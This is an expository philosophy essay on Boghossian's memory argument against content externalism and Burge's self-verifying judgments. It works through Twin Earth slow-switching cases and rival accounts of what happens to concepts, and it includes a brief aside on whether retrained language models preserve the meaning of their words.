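# The memory argument against externalist self-knowledge, and whether memory preserves the content of past thoughts in people and in retrained AI models

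## What are content externalism, slow switching and knowledge of one's own thoughts?

People can usually say what they were thinking yesterday unless they have forgotten it. Content externalism, a widely held view in the philosophy of mind, is the view that what a thought is about, and so its content, depends partly on the thinker's physical or social surroundings. It appears to imply that someone whose surroundings changed without their noticing could be unable to know what they were thinking before the change, even if they had forgotten nothing. Boghossian (1989) used this possibility in *Content and Self-Knowledge* to argue against externalist accounts of self-knowledge. Tyler Burge, his main target, later replied with an account of memory. Both the argument and the reply start from a thought experiment about another planet.

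### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is just like Earth except for the liquid in its lakes and rain. That liquid is a compound with a long formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ, instead of H2O, but it tastes like water and quenches thirst. The English speakers of Twin Earth call it "water"; philosophers on Earth call it twater. Suppose it is 1750, when nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar, on Earth, has an exact double on Twin Earth, with the same appearance, feelings and interior monologue. (Human bodies are mostly H2O, so the double could not be exact, but philosophers ignore this as an accident of the example.) When Oscar says "water" he refers to H2O, and when his double says it he refers to XYZ, though nothing in either man's mind accounts for the difference.

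Putnam argued that the two words already differed in meaning in 1750, before anyone could tell the liquids apart, because of how people explain such a word. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" assumes that the liquid in it is the same as most of what they and their fellow speakers have called "water". Whether it is the same is a scientific question that may take a long time to settle. An English speaker of 1750 who came across some XYZ would have called it "water" and would have been wrong. Later chemists could have exposed the mistake without changing what the word meant. Putnam also gave a more everyday example. He said he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his words "elm" and "beech" still referred to elms and beeches respectively, as everybody else's did.

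Externalists get from words to thoughts by relying on the principle that a term's meaning determines what it refers to, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) associates with Gottlob Frege and Rudolf Carnap. Oscar's term and his double's refer to different things, so if the principle is right, the terms differ in meaning, and the thoughts the two men express with them differ in content. Oscar thinks that water is wet, while his double thinks that twater is wet. According to *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* (Ball 2007), the double does not even seem to have the concept of water, since nobody on his planet has dealt with water or conceived of H2O.

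Opponents can question the principle. The word "I" arguably has one meaning for all English speakers but refers to a different person depending on who says it, and perhaps "water" works in a similar way. Putnam once held something like this about words for natural kinds, but Burge argued against it at length and Putnam gave it up, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*. Other philosophers accept that Oscar and his double differ in content but posit a further, "narrow" kind of content that the two men share. David Chalmers, for example, treats narrow content as a function from an environment to the ordinary content that the thought has there. Narrow content would stay the same if a person moved to another planet, and knowing it would perhaps raise no special difficulty. But the puzzle about memory concerns ordinary content, which is what people report when they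 say that someone thinks that water is wet.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued about thoughts directly and varied the community instead of the chemistry. A man has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, such as that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes, falsely, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction, which suggests that he was thinking about arthritis all along and had got something wrong about it. Burge then imagines the same man with the same bodily history and sensations, who has heard and spoken the same words. The only difference is that doctors and dictionaries in his community apply "arthritis" to a wider range of rheumatoid ailments. In that community, what he tells the doctor about his thigh is true. But the word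 as he uses it does not mean arthritis, and he has no other word that does, so Burge concludes that he has no thoughts about arthritis. Boghossian calls the concept he has instead *tharthritis*.

Burge's arguments rely on the fact that people can think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about its nature. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opponents would have to deny this fact, and few philosophers now reject Burge's conclusion. This may slightly overstate the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists more than a dozen philosophers who reject the conclusion or the reasoning behind it, and the case for it depends heavily on judgments about imagined people. Someone who isn't inclined to say that Oscar and his double think different things will find the arguments less convincing.

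### The slow switch

In Putnam's story, two people each stay on their own planet. Burge's 1988 paper "Individualism and Self-Knowledge" describes a single thinker who is moved between environments. Gibbons (1996) tells the story in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*. One night, while Oscar is asleep, someone transports him to Twin Earth. He wakes in a place that looks just like the one where he fell asleep, points to the liquid coming out of the tap and says "That's water." This is false, because his word and his thoughts are still about H2O.

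Putnam's account of pointing suggests why the content of Oscar's thoughts does not change on the first day. Even after the overnight switch, nearly everything that Oscar has ever called "water" is H2O, and so is nearly everything that the people he learned the word from called "water". He is like an astronaut from Earth who lands on Twin Earth, reports that its oceans are full of water, and would withdraw the report on learning the chemistry.

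Gibbons holds that Oscar acquires the concept that fits his new surroundings after several years of drinking XYZ, swimming in it, and talking about it with neighbours who have only ever used "water" to mean XYZ. When Oscar then points at the tap and says "That's water", he speaks the truth. Nobody specifies when the change happens. Boghossian requires only that the thinker stay long enough, and reports that most externalists agree the thinker would eventually acquire the new concept. They disagree about whether he would also keep the old one.

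Oscar notices neither the move nor the later change in his concepts, since XYZ looks and tastes as water did and the conceptual change doesn't show up in his experience. Burge granted this in 1988, in a passage that the lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) quote: for the person there would be "no difference in the way things 'feel.'" Boghossian uses the example of coins of identical metal, size and design, some worth five cents and some ten, depending only on which mint struck them. Nobody could tell a coin's value just by looking at it, however closely. On the externalist view, Oscar's thoughts before and after the switch are like two such coins. Asking himself whether he still thinks about the same stuff would not help, because he would have to ask the question using his present concepts. If someone asked him whether he had recently had thoughts involving a concept much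 like his present one but distinct from it, he would presumably say no, and he would be wrong.

Less extreme switches happen in real life. "Chicory" and "endive" swap their references between American and British English, so an American who settled in Britain could gradually come to mean the other salad green by each word without noticing.

### Knowing one's own thoughts without looking at the world

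Philosophers often say that people know their own thoughts "from the armchair", meaning without deliberately investigating the world around them. Boghossian's example is the thought that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias. Anyone who thinks this knows at once that they thought it. They cannot have worked it out from their own behaviour, because the thought has not yet had time to affect it. To know what other people think, one has to go by what they say and do.

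Boghossian makes the fairly modest claim that when people know what they think, they normally know it without consulting evidence. He rejects both parts of René Descartes's view that the mind's knowledge of itself is infallible and complete, since people deceive themselves and have thoughts they are unaware of.

Externalism seems to threaten even that. If Oscar's thought is about water partly because there is H2O in his surroundings, then to know that it is about water and not twater, he would apparently have to know which liquid is around him, and he could find that out only by doing chemistry. Boghossian himself thinks this argument is too quick. A person can know by looking that they hold a dime without ruling out every imaginable counterfeit, as long as counterfeits are not a realistic possibility where they are. But for someone who really has been moved back and forth between the planets,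 a thought about twater is a realistic possibility.

### Burge's self-verifying judgments

Burge thinks the trouble comes from picturing self-knowledge as a kind of looking, in which the observer is separate from the thought. He considers Descartes's "I think" and fuller versions of it, such as "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration". This is a second-order thought, meaning a thought about one's own thought. Nobody can make that judgment without thinking, in making it, that writing requires concentration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* compares this to writing, since one has to write "water is wet" in order to write "I am thinking that water is wet". Because the judgment asserts only that this thought is occurring, making the judgment is enough to make it true. Burge calls such judgments self-verifying.

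The environment cannot cause a mismatch between a first-order thought and the second-order thought about it, because the second-order thought contains the first-order one. Kraay (2002), in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, quotes Burge's description of the second-order content as "logically locked" onto the first-order content. Before the switch Oscar judges "I am thinking that water is wet", and that is what he is thinking. Years later the same words express the judgment that he is thinking that twater is wet, and he is right again. In between, it may be unclear which liquid his word refers to, but the unclarity affects the thought and the report of it alike. He does not have to check his surroundings before making these judgments. Bernecker (2025) explains in *Remembering Memory* that if someone can think that water is wet at all, the outside conditions for thinking it must already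 hold.

In Oscar's judgment, "thinking" means only having a content in mind, so the judgment does not guarantee that he believes that water is wet, as opposed to hoping it or just considering it. Nor does it give him what philosophers call comparative knowledge, the knowledge that his thought has this content rather than a look-alike content. Most defenders of Burge's approach accept this limit, but some critics doubt that what remains counts as knowledge. A lost hiker who says "I am here now" also speaks the truth every time, but is still lost. The comparison is a fair warning, but it is not quite fair to Burge. The hiker's "here" does not connect the place with anything else the hiker knows, whereas Oscar's judgment uses the same concept as the rest of his thinking about the stuff in the tap, so he can reason with it.

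For memory, the most important restriction is that the judgment verifies itself only if the thought it reports occurs within it. Boghossian points out that "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" is therefore not self-verifying, however short the interval. The earlier thought was a separate event, and a person could make the later judgment without having had it. He thinks such cases are central to self-knowledge, so a theory that leaves them out misses a great deal. Such a theory also leaves out lasting beliefs and desires, as well as fears, since one can judge that one fears something without fearing it. In his 1988 paper, Burge himself allowed that a person who learned of the switches might ask whether yesterday's thought was about water or twater "and yet not know the answer", and said that such questions about memory "require a more complex story". If Oscar is thinking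 on Tuesday that water is wet, he can know then that he is thinking it just by making the judgment. On Wednesday that judgment is over, and any direct knowledge he has of Tuesday's thought must come through memory.

A related question arises for language models, which are AI systems that produce text. A model's weights are the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts and that determine how it responds to any input. Its context is the text and other input it has available while producing a given output. Retraining is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. Suppose a company retrains a model on a large body of text in which a familiar word has come to stand for something new. If the content of the model's words depends on what the writers of its training text were talking about, that content may shift while the word stays the same and nothing in the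 context marks the change. We can then ask about the model, as we did about Oscar, whether it could know afterwards what it had meant before. It is an open question whether models have thoughts in the sense people do, but the puzzle can arise as long as their words are about something.

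## How does Boghossian's memory argument work?

Burge's self-verifying judgments cannot be false, but they may not be knowledge, since a person can believe something true without knowing it. Boghossian uses the memory argument to try to show that they are not knowledge. The argument takes up only a couple of paragraphs near the end of *Content and Self-Knowledge*, after he has criticised the other ways people might know their thoughts.

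### Inference, inner observation or nothing

Boghossian thinks people could know their own thoughts in only three ways. They could infer what they think from other things they believe, they could observe their thoughts by looking inward in some way, or their knowledge could be based on nothing, or at least on no empirical evidence.

Boghossian's main argument that not all self-knowledge is inferential assumes internalism about justification, the view that a belief is justified only if it is reasonable from the believer's own standpoint. In his example, a man called Sam believes, for no good reason, that he is clairvoyant. Sam comes to believe that the President is in New York, although every news report places the President in Washington. The reports are a hoax, and Sam's powers work. Boghossian still denies that Sam's belief is justified, because it is irrational from Sam's own standpoint.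 If that is right, anyone who infers one belief from another must know that they hold the belief they start from. Suppose I infer from another of my beliefs that I believe it will rain. I must already know that I have that other belief, and if I can know this only by a further inference, I need a third belief, and so on. To stop this regress, some self-knowledge must not be inferential, though the rest may be. Philosophers who reject internalism can avoid the regress.

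Boghossian argues against inner observation on the grounds that inspecting a thing reveals only its intrinsic properties, whereas a thought's content depends on its relations to other things. Littlejohn (2009), in *Content and Justification*, a review of Boghossian's collected papers, replies that people know some relations without inference, for example that a lump of metal is in their left hand. This is a good objection to the general principle, but it is weaker in Oscar's case. His thought is about water partly because of years of contact with H2O, and he cannot see that history the way he can see where his hand is. Boghossian adds that the difficulty would remain even if externalism were false. Many philosophers who think that content depends only on what is inside the head take it to depend on a thought's causal role, meaning what typically causes the thought and what it leads to, and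 nobody can discover a thought's causal role by inspecting it.

The remaining option is that self-knowledge is based on nothing. Boghossian's example of such knowledge is the judgment "I am here now", which is true and justified whenever someone thinks it, even without evidence. He doubts that self-knowledge in general is like this. People can attend more or less closely to their thoughts, adults describe their inner states better than children do, and everyone sometimes gets them wrong. These facts would be hard to explain if self-knowledge did not depend on gathering information. Lecture slides for MIT's *topics in philosophy of mind* (2005) contain a reply. People can apparently know that there is a hand in front of them without inferring it from evidence, and they can also be mistaken about such things, so knowledge without evidence need not be infallible.

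Burge's self-verifying judgments belong under this last heading. Boghossian has already argued that they make up only a small part of self-knowledge, but he concedes that even a small part would matter, because if Oscar knows directly that he is thinking that water is wet, then people can directly know thoughts whose content depends on their environment. So Boghossian has to argue that Oscar's judgment is not knowledge, which he does by asking what happens to it later.

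### The platitude and the premises

Burge had allowed that a person who learned of the switches might not know whether yesterday's thought was about water or twater. Boghossian finds this puzzling because it seems to mean that the person knows now what he is thinking now, but will not know it tomorrow. Boghossian takes it to be a platitude that if S knows something at t1, and at a later time t2 remembers everything S knew at t1, then S knows that thing at t2. If I knew on Monday what I paid for a coat, and by Friday I have forgotten nothing, then I still know on Friday. Someone who does not know on Friday must either have forgotten or never have known. Boghossian rules out forgetting in the case of the switched thinker, and concludes that the thinker never knew what he was thinking.

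Peter Ludlow later set the argument out in numbered steps, which Kraay quotes. Slightly reworded, they are:

- **M1.** If S forgets nothing, S knows at t2 what S knew at t1.
- **M2.** S forgets nothing.
- **M3.** S does not know at t2 what S was thinking at t1.
- **Conclusion.** S did not know at t1 what S was thinking at t1.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Let F stand for "S forgets nothing between t1 and t2", K1 for "S knows at t1 that S is thinking at t1 that water is wet", and K2 for "S knows at t2 that S was thinking at t1 that water is wet". Applied to this piece of knowledge, M1 becomes "if F, then if K1, then K2". M2 is F, so if K1, then K2. M3 is the denial of K2, so K1 is false. K1 and K2 must concern the same fact, because if M3 were about some other fact that S fails to know at t2, nothing would follow about K1.

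### Oscar's ten years on Twin Earth

Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth on the night of 1 June 2000 and leaves him there. Suppose also, as Boghossian does for simplicity, that Oscar's new concept eventually replaces his old one.

| Date | Oscar's situation | What he thinks | What someone asks him, and what he can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2000 (t1) | He is waiting for a bus on Earth in heavy rain. | He thinks that water is wet, and judges that he is thinking this. | A friend asks what he is thinking. He says that he is thinking that water is wet, and he is right. |
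| 2 June 2000 | He wakes up on Twin Earth and notices nothing. | His thoughts are still about water. | A neighbour asks what is in his glass. He says "water", and he is wrong. |
| 1 June 2010, morning (t2) | He has lived among twater drinkers for ten years and still knows nothing of the move. | The thoughts he expresses with "water" are about twater. | His wife asks what he was thinking at the bus stop. He says at once that he was thinking that water is wet. In his mouth this now means that he was thinking that twater is wet, which is false. |
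| 1 June 2010, afternoon (still t2) | A visitor tells him that someone once moved him from one planet to the other, but not when. | He now understands that there are two liquids and that he has called both of them "water". | The visitor asks whether his thought at the bus stop was about water or twater. He does not know. |

Boghossian himself writes about yesterday and today instead of dates ten years apart. A slow switch cannot happen overnight, but his thinker has already moved between the planets many times. If Oscar had spent decades alternating between Earth and Twin Earth, and learned of it on a Wednesday, he could not say whether Tuesday's thought was about water or twater, even though nobody had moved him since Monday and none of his concepts had changed. Repeated switching can therefore raise the visitor's question without a switch between t1 and t2.

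### Why accept M1 and M2?

M1 comes from the platitude, and it fits a common philosophical view of memory. According to Bernecker, philosophers have standardly held that memory's function is to preserve knowledge over time, so to remember something is to know it because one learned it earlier. Bernecker rejects this view, and other critics look for ways to lose knowledge without forgetting.

Boghossian can stipulate M2 because he needs only one possible case in which the thinker forgets nothing and still does not know what he thought. He can choose a thinker with an excellent memory, just as a physicist can consider a surface without friction. He also argues that forgetting is irrelevant, since it would be odd if thoughts whose content depends on the environment were easy to know but peculiarly hard to remember. But the stipulation is legitimate only if it is consistent with the rest of the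 story, and some critics doubt that it is. One suggestion in the MIT slides, for instance, is that the switched thinker loses some information, whether or not we call that forgetting.

### Two grounds for M3

Boghossian says it is "quite clear" that S will not know tomorrow what he thought today. By then S can no longer make a self-verifying judgment about today's thought, and Boghossian sees no other way for S to know it without inference. S would have to find out which planet he had been on, and for how long. Later writers have defended M3 on two grounds. These are easy to confuse because both are true of Oscar on the afternoon of 1 June 2010.

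One possibility is that Oscar has lost the concept of water. As Gibbons points out, nobody can know what they cannot think. Without the concept of water, Oscar cannot think that he once thought that water is wet. Kraay notes that on this assumption Oscar cannot make any judgment at all about his earlier thought, self-verifying or not. This establishes M3, but only for a thinker who has lost the old concept, and Boghossian regards the case where the thinker keeps both concepts as coherent and more interesting. It also makes M2 harder to accept, because a man who can no longer think what he once thought has lost something, and it is not obvious that he has "forgotten nothing".

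The other ground is that Oscar cannot say whether his thought was about water or twater. This does not require him to have lost a concept, and it fits Boghossian's question of why S does not know whether yesterday's thought was a water thought or a twater thought. But on this ground the condition on validity is hard to meet. Burge claimed that Oscar knows at t1 that he is thinking that water is wet, not that Oscar has the comparative knowledge that his thought is about water rather than twater. If Oscar lacks only comparative knowledge at t2, he may never have had it, and M3 does not concern the knowledge that Burge attributed to him.

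Boghossian needs a further principle to close the gap, namely that someone who cannot tell whether he was having one thought or another does not know that he was having the first. Anthony Brueckner's version, which Jackman quotes in *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, concerns present thoughts. Brueckner argues that anyone who knows their thought is about dripping water also knows that it is not about dripping twater. But everything would seem the same to them if it were about twater, so they do not know that it isn't, and therefore do not know that it is about water. The principle is too strong as stated, because people can know a dime when they see one without ruling out every imaginable counterfeit. It is more plausible when the alternative is a realistic possibility, as a twater thought is for a man who has repeatedly been moved between the planets.

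The restricted principle may support M3, but it can also make the appeal to memory unnecessary. If Oscar has been switching for decades by t1, a twater thought is already a realistic possibility at t1, and he cannot rule it out then either. Boghossian uses this reasoning earlier in the paper, against inner observation, without mentioning memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later argument by Sanford Goldberg that also uses no premises about memory. The memory argument adds something only if M3 is more convincing than the direct claim that Oscar does not know at t1. I think it is, at least for the informed Oscar. Few people would say that he knows the answer to the visitor's question, but many would say that he knew what he was thinking at the bus stop.

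### Does Oscar have to learn of the switch?

Gibbons, Jackman and Littlejohn present the argument with a thinker who learns of the switches, as in the passage from Burge that prompted it. In the versions given by Kraay and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the thinker does not know about them. Boghossian also describes a thinker who suspects nothing earlier in his paper.

In the afternoon, Oscar admits that he does not know, so M3 is hard to deny. But he has just received alarming news, and news can make a person lose knowledge without forgetting anything. Suppose a witness knows she saw a blue car. A detective then tells her, truly, that the street lamps there make many green cars look blue. She remembers the car as well as ever, but she may no longer know that it was blue. If the visitor's news has the same effect on Oscar, M1 is false of him, and we can't infer from his ignorance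 in the afternoon what he knew at the bus stop.

In the morning, nobody has told Oscar anything, so M1 is easier to defend. But M3 now needs an explanation, since Oscar answers his wife's question without hesitation. If he has lost the concept of water, M3 is true because he cannot think the correct answer. If he has kept it, his answer may well be correct, and Boghossian has to say that it is still not knowledge. He argues that whether a possibility is relevant does not depend on whether the person is aware of it. Where a lot of counterfeit money is circulating, a man has to be able to rule out that his coin is fake before he knows that it is a dime, even if he has never heard of counterfeiting. By the same reasoning, Oscar's ignorance in the morning does not depend on the visitor, who only makes him aware of it.

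The argument therefore depends on the case in which Oscar hasn't been told of the switch, even though the case in which he has makes it more vivid. If Oscar still knows in the morning what he was thinking at the bus stop, and stops knowing only when he hears the news in the afternoon, then the news explains the change and we have no reason to say that he never knew. Gibbons believes, roughly, that a thinker who has kept both concepts knows his past thoughts until someone tells him of the switch. To answer this objection, Boghossian has to defend M3 for the morning, before Oscar hears the news.

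### What would follow if the argument succeeded?

The argument would show that Oscar did not know at t1 that he was thinking that water is wet, but not that his judgment was false or could have been false. A person can produce a statement that is guaranteed to be true without knowing that it is true, as when a pupil copies out a theorem in a language she cannot read. The comparison is imperfect because Oscar understands his own judgment. Boghossian admits that he owes an account of what self-verifying judgments are if they are not knowledge, but says he lacks the space to give one.

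The result would also matter for people who have never left Earth. Burge says people are entitled to these judgments because they make them in a self-verifying way. If Oscar's judgment is self-verifying and still not knowledge, then self-verification is not enough for knowledge, and Burge has to find something else that people on Earth have and Oscar lacks. He could perhaps say that a judgment is knowledge when it is self-verifying and no switches are happening nearby. Ordinary people would then keep their self-knowledge, but partly because of facts about their surroundings that they have not checked.

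Some philosophers think that switches happen all the time. Jackman reports an example from Keith Butler about a brand of cola with slightly different recipes in Europe and the United States. Butler argues that someone who has drunk it in both places would have acquired two concepts without noticing, and could not tell which one she was using when she thought that colas taste good. Jackman answers that both drinks count as the same cola because they come from the same company, and that a rival's copy would not count even if its recipe were identical. That seems right about cola, and it suggests that real switches are less common than Butler supposes.

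The version with a single switch would apply to far more people. On 1 June 2000, nobody has switched Oscar yet. Suppose a woman next to him at the bus stop is also thinking that water is wet, and she spends the rest of her life on Earth. It would be strange if she knew what she was thinking and he did not, only because someone was going to switch him that night. So if the argument shows that Oscar did not know, it appears to show that she did not know either, and neither does anyone else whose thoughts depend on their environment in this way. This gives some force to a complaint in lecture notes from Notre Dame that the argument seems to prove too much. Boghossian's own thinker has been switching for a long time, so his case does not raise the same worry, but we can also conclude less from it about people who are never switched.

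Even if the memory argument succeeds, it doesn't show that externalism is false, because an externalist could accept the result and look for a better account of self-knowledge than Burge's. It also wouldn't clearly favour externalism's opponents. Jackman returns to Burge's arthritis patient, whom he calls Bert. Opponents of externalism usually say that Bert had an idiosyncratic concept, tharthritis, until his doctor corrected him, and that he then acquired the ordinary concept of arthritis. But Bert doesn't notice any change of concept, and says that he used to have a false belief about arthritis. If someone asked whether he had recently used a similar but different concept, he would presumably say no. He has forgotten nothing, so Boghossian's question of whether he ever knew what he was thinking applies to him too. Corrections of this kind are common in ordinary life, unlike switches between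 planets.

Boghossian does not believe the sceptical claim that people fail to know their own minds. He calls it a paradox, in which apparently acceptable premises lead to an unacceptable conclusion. He says that self-knowledge is part of how people ordinarily understand themselves and that notions such as intentional action presuppose it, so he does not think anyone could simply give it up. He ends the paper confident that self-knowledge is based on inference, inner observation or nothing, but unable to say which. In 2008, when he reprinted the paper in a collection, he still thought nobody had explained how people could know their own minds if externalism were true. Littlejohn, reviewing the collection, wished Boghossian had said why the intervening replies had not satisfied him, and doubted that a deep difficulty remained.

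## What happens to the old concept after a slow switch?

To defend M3 for the morning of 1 June 2010, Boghossian has to say what happened to the concept Oscar had at the bus stop. Externalists disagree about whether Oscar still has that concept after ten years among twater drinkers.

### Four accounts of Oscar's word

On the displacement account, the new concept replaces the old one. By 2010 Oscar means twater whenever he says "water", even when he is talking about his childhood. On the cohabitation account, he has both concepts without realising it. His word expresses the old one when he recalls a swim on Earth, and the new one when he asks a waiter on Twin Earth for a glass of water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* lists two more possibilities. Oscar may have acquired a merged concept that covers both liquids, much as "jade" covers two minerals,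 or there may be no fact about which concept his word expresses.

On the displacement account, Oscar's answer to his wife is false, but on the cohabitation account it can be true. On the merged account, he in effect tells her that he was thinking about water-or-twater. This is false because he had no such concept in 2000, but it is a smaller mistake than saying he was thinking about twater. If the meaning of his word is indeterminate, there may be no fact about whether his answer is true, and therefore no fact about whether he knows it. In that case, Boghossian could not use M3 as a premise.

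| Account | What "water" means when Oscar answers his wife | Does M3 hold in the morning? |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Twater | Yes, because he cannot think the correct answer |
| Cohabitation | Water, if the old concept is the one at work | Only if his true answer falls short of knowledge |
| Merged concept | Water or twater | Yes, if the merged concept has replaced the old one. If he has kept the old one too, as for cohabitation |
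| Indeterminacy | Nothing definite | Not definitely |

Boghossian assumed displacement in 1989 because it was traditional, although he found cohabitation more interesting. In his 1988 paper, Burge mentions occasions when the switched person is definitely thinking one thought and others when they are definitely thinking its twin. That fits either account, since one concept might replace the other at each move. Ten years later, in a footnote that Kraay quotes, Burge wrote that "Cohabitation was always the assumed case". He said he had left displacement out of the 1988 paper largely because he thought it clearly implausible.

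### The two Vinnies

Gibbons can easily see how contact with a new liquid could give someone a concept, but not how it could take one away. If Oscar says that the water was really salty the first time he swam in the ocean as a child, it seems fairly clear to Gibbons that Oscar is thinking about the liquid he swam in then, wherever he lives now.

Someone who favours displacement may not share that judgment, but Gibbons also argues from what externalists already accept. They hold that a difference in causal history can make Oscar's thoughts differ in content from his double's, and his thoughts in 2010 differ from those he had in 2000. It should then be able to do the same for two thoughts Oscar has on the same day, unless those thoughts cannot have different histories, and it seems that they can.

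In Gibbons's example, you have two cousins called Vinnie, one on each side of the family, who look alike. You have met both men, but never together, and you think you have only one cousin called Vinnie. You keep everything you learn about either of them in a single mental file, which means you treat facts about one as bearing on facts about the other.

Suppose there is a Vinnie on each side of your family. At dinner with your mother's relatives, you remember their Vinnie dancing at your Aunt Clara's wedding, and you say "Vinnie sure can dance." Later that evening, having forgotten that conversation, you are discussing a party at your uncle Tony's with your father's relatives. You remember the other Vinnie dancing there, perhaps with exactly the same picture in your mind, and you say the same sentence. Gibbons argues that you have talked about two different men, because a different memory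 caused you to speak each time. If a difference in reference brings a difference in content, you have also expressed two different thoughts, though you could not tell them apart.

He considers three ways of resisting this. All your "Vinnie" thoughts might be about whichever cousin is the main source of the information in the file, or they might all be about both cousins, or there might be no fact about which cousin any of them is about. The first view would explain how contact with a new liquid could remove a concept. After enough years on Twin Earth, most of the information in Oscar's "water" file would come from twater, so all his "water" thoughts, including his childhood memories, would be about twater. Gibbons objects to all three views with a case in which you ask one Vinnie the time while the other is nowhere nearby. If you say five minutes later that Vinnie just told you it was around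 ten, you are surely talking about the man you asked, even if most of the information in the file comes from his cousin.

The example makes a good case that one word can have two contents for the same person, but its implications for Oscar's answer to his wife are less clear. At the dinner, your memory, the conversation and your listeners' understanding all point to the same Vinnie. Oscar's memory points to water, but his wife has only ever dealt with twater and takes him to be talking about that. Gibbons also grants that many "Vinnie" thoughts are not definitely about either man. For example, you might believe that Vinnie is a lawyer partly because of evidence about one cousin and partly because of evidence about the other. Oscar's general belief that water is wet is rather like this, since by 2010 it rests on years of experience with both liquids. But his belief about what he was thinking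 at the bus stop goes back to one occasion on Earth, so it is easier to argue that the old concept survives in that memory than in his general beliefs about water.

Even if both concepts survive until the morning, Gibbons thinks the visitor's news changes them in the afternoon. Oscar now knows there are two liquids, so he stops treating his beliefs about one as evidence about the other. Neither of his concepts now works the way his old one did, and Gibbons concludes that both are new.

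### When is a switch complete?

Boghossian's "long enough" doesn't specify how long a switch takes, and Heal (1998) asks what would make one complete. If someone asked Oscar in his first few days on Twin Earth what he meant by "water", he might list what he had a bath in last week, what is in this glass, what he skated on last winter and what comes out of that tap. Some of these samples are H2O and some are XYZ.

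Heal's suggestion builds on Putnam's view that samples set the standard for a word like "water". People can use such a word only because they remember particular samples and can usually recognise them again. A slow switch would therefore be complete once remembered samples from Twin Earth had replaced the old ones as the standard for "water".

This is more informative than "long enough", but it doesn't clearly help anyone who believes in displacement. Heal herself thinks the switch would probably never be completed. In her view, Oscar's memories keep their content, and he ends up confusing two kinds of liquid. M2 makes displacement even harder to explain, because if Oscar forgets nothing, then in 2010 he still remembers the bath and the ice. Perhaps he could remember these samples even though they no longer set the standard for his word. But if a switch requires the old samples to fade, a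 thinker with a perfect memory would be the least likely to lose the old concept.

In *The Slow-switching Slowdown Showdown*, Mandik (2010) raises a puzzle about how fast a switch happens. He imagines Slow Earth, a version of Twin Earth where almost everything takes a hundred times longer. If a switch takes a year on Twin Earth, it would apparently take a hundred years on Slow Earth. But Oscar's concept of an hour should be switching too, and Mandik argues that externalists who accept the slower rate contradict themselves about which facts determine the content of thoughts about time. For "water" alone, Heal's suggestion gives part of an answer, because the rate would depend on how quickly Oscar collects new samples that he remembers. It leaves open how many he would need.

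### Goldberg's rules for interpreting an utterance

If Oscar has two concepts, we need a way to decide which one he is using when he says "water". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost no externalist has discussed this at length. One exception is Goldberg (2005), whose *(Nonstandard) lessons of world-switching cases* offers some tentative rules. Normally, we should interpret Oscar's words by his current surroundings, so when he orders a glass of water in 2010 he means twater. This default does not apply if he has only just arrived, which is why he is wrong about what is in his glass on 2 June 2000.

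Two other considerations may override the default. One is that Oscar's reasons for a belief make sense only if the belief is about his earlier surroundings. The other is that he intends to report a particular event from memory, and that event happened on Earth. Goldberg is unsure whether either is enough by itself, but he suggests that either would be if Oscar would also reject the Twin Earth reading of his words once he learned of the switch.

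Oscar's answer to his wife reports a particular event on Earth. Whether he would reject the Twin Earth reading depends on how much he learns. If someone told him the whole story, including the date, he would presumably say he had meant the stuff on Earth. But the visitor leaves out the date, so Oscar would not know which reading to reject. Goldberg's rules therefore favour the old concept only if we imagine telling Oscar everything.

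Relying on what Oscar intends is also a problem, because he could refer to the right liquid without still having the concept of water. He may intend to talk about the stuff he was thinking of at the bus stop, and that description picks out H2O even if the only concept he has left is that of twater. The encyclopedia makes this point about a sentence comparing past and present drinks.

### Is the choice principled or convenient?

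Some of the support for cohabitation comes from what it would let externalists say. Gibbons observes that displacement leaves no way to save knowledge of past thoughts, and adds that this may be a further reason to prefer cohabitation. Kraay presumes that the empirical evidence does not settle the matter, and prefers cohabitation because it avoids the unwelcome consequences of displacement. This is a weak reply to Boghossian, who argues that externalists are stuck with such consequences. The points about the two Vinnies and about remembered samples avoid this problem, because they concern how words and thoughts get their reference and their strength does not depend on the memory argument.

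Philosophers do not always choose the account that suits their side. Ludlow and Brueckner accept displacement while defending Burge, even though displacement makes M3 easiest to defend. In *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, Boghossian says that he argued for cohabitation in 1994, on externalist assumptions, even though it leaves him without the simplest defence of M3.

He did, however, use cohabitation to raise a different problem for externalists. In his example, a switched thinker called Peter, now on Twin Earth, believes that whoever floats on water gets wet, remembers that Pavarotti once floated on water, and concludes that Pavarotti once got wet. If the general belief is about twater and the memory is about water, the inference is invalid. Peter cannot discover this by reflection, however careful, so it seems that a fully rational person could be unable to avoid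 a simple fallacy. Peter would not commit the fallacy if his new concepts had displaced the old ones, and Michael Tye argued in 1998 that each slow switch does completely displace the old concepts. Burge accepted cohabitation but argued that the way memory works in reasoning prevents the equivocation.

Kraay reports a similar objection from Ludlow. Someone who has fallen into twater might reason that they are thinking that water is wet and also thought so before the switch, so they have thought it at least twice. On the cohabitation account, this reasoning is mistaken. Kraay replies that an argument can seem sound without being sound. Someone who sees Phosphorus in the morning and Hesperus in the evening might conclude that they have seen two stars, although both names refer to Venus. That is fair, but Peter has only one word and no idea that there is anything to ask, whereas the stargazer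 has two names and can ask whether they refer to the same thing.

Boghossian therefore wonders whether Peter really has both concepts. Anyone who has the concepts of coriander and diamond can ask whether coriander is diamond, however silly the question. Peter cannot deliberately ask whether twater is water, because he thinks he has a single concept. Boghossian leaves open whether this counts against cohabitation or only shows that people can have concepts they cannot freely combine. The Vinnie example favours the second view. Until you learn there are two cousins, you cannot ask whether one Vinnie is the other, but you can still think about the man you saw at the wedding.

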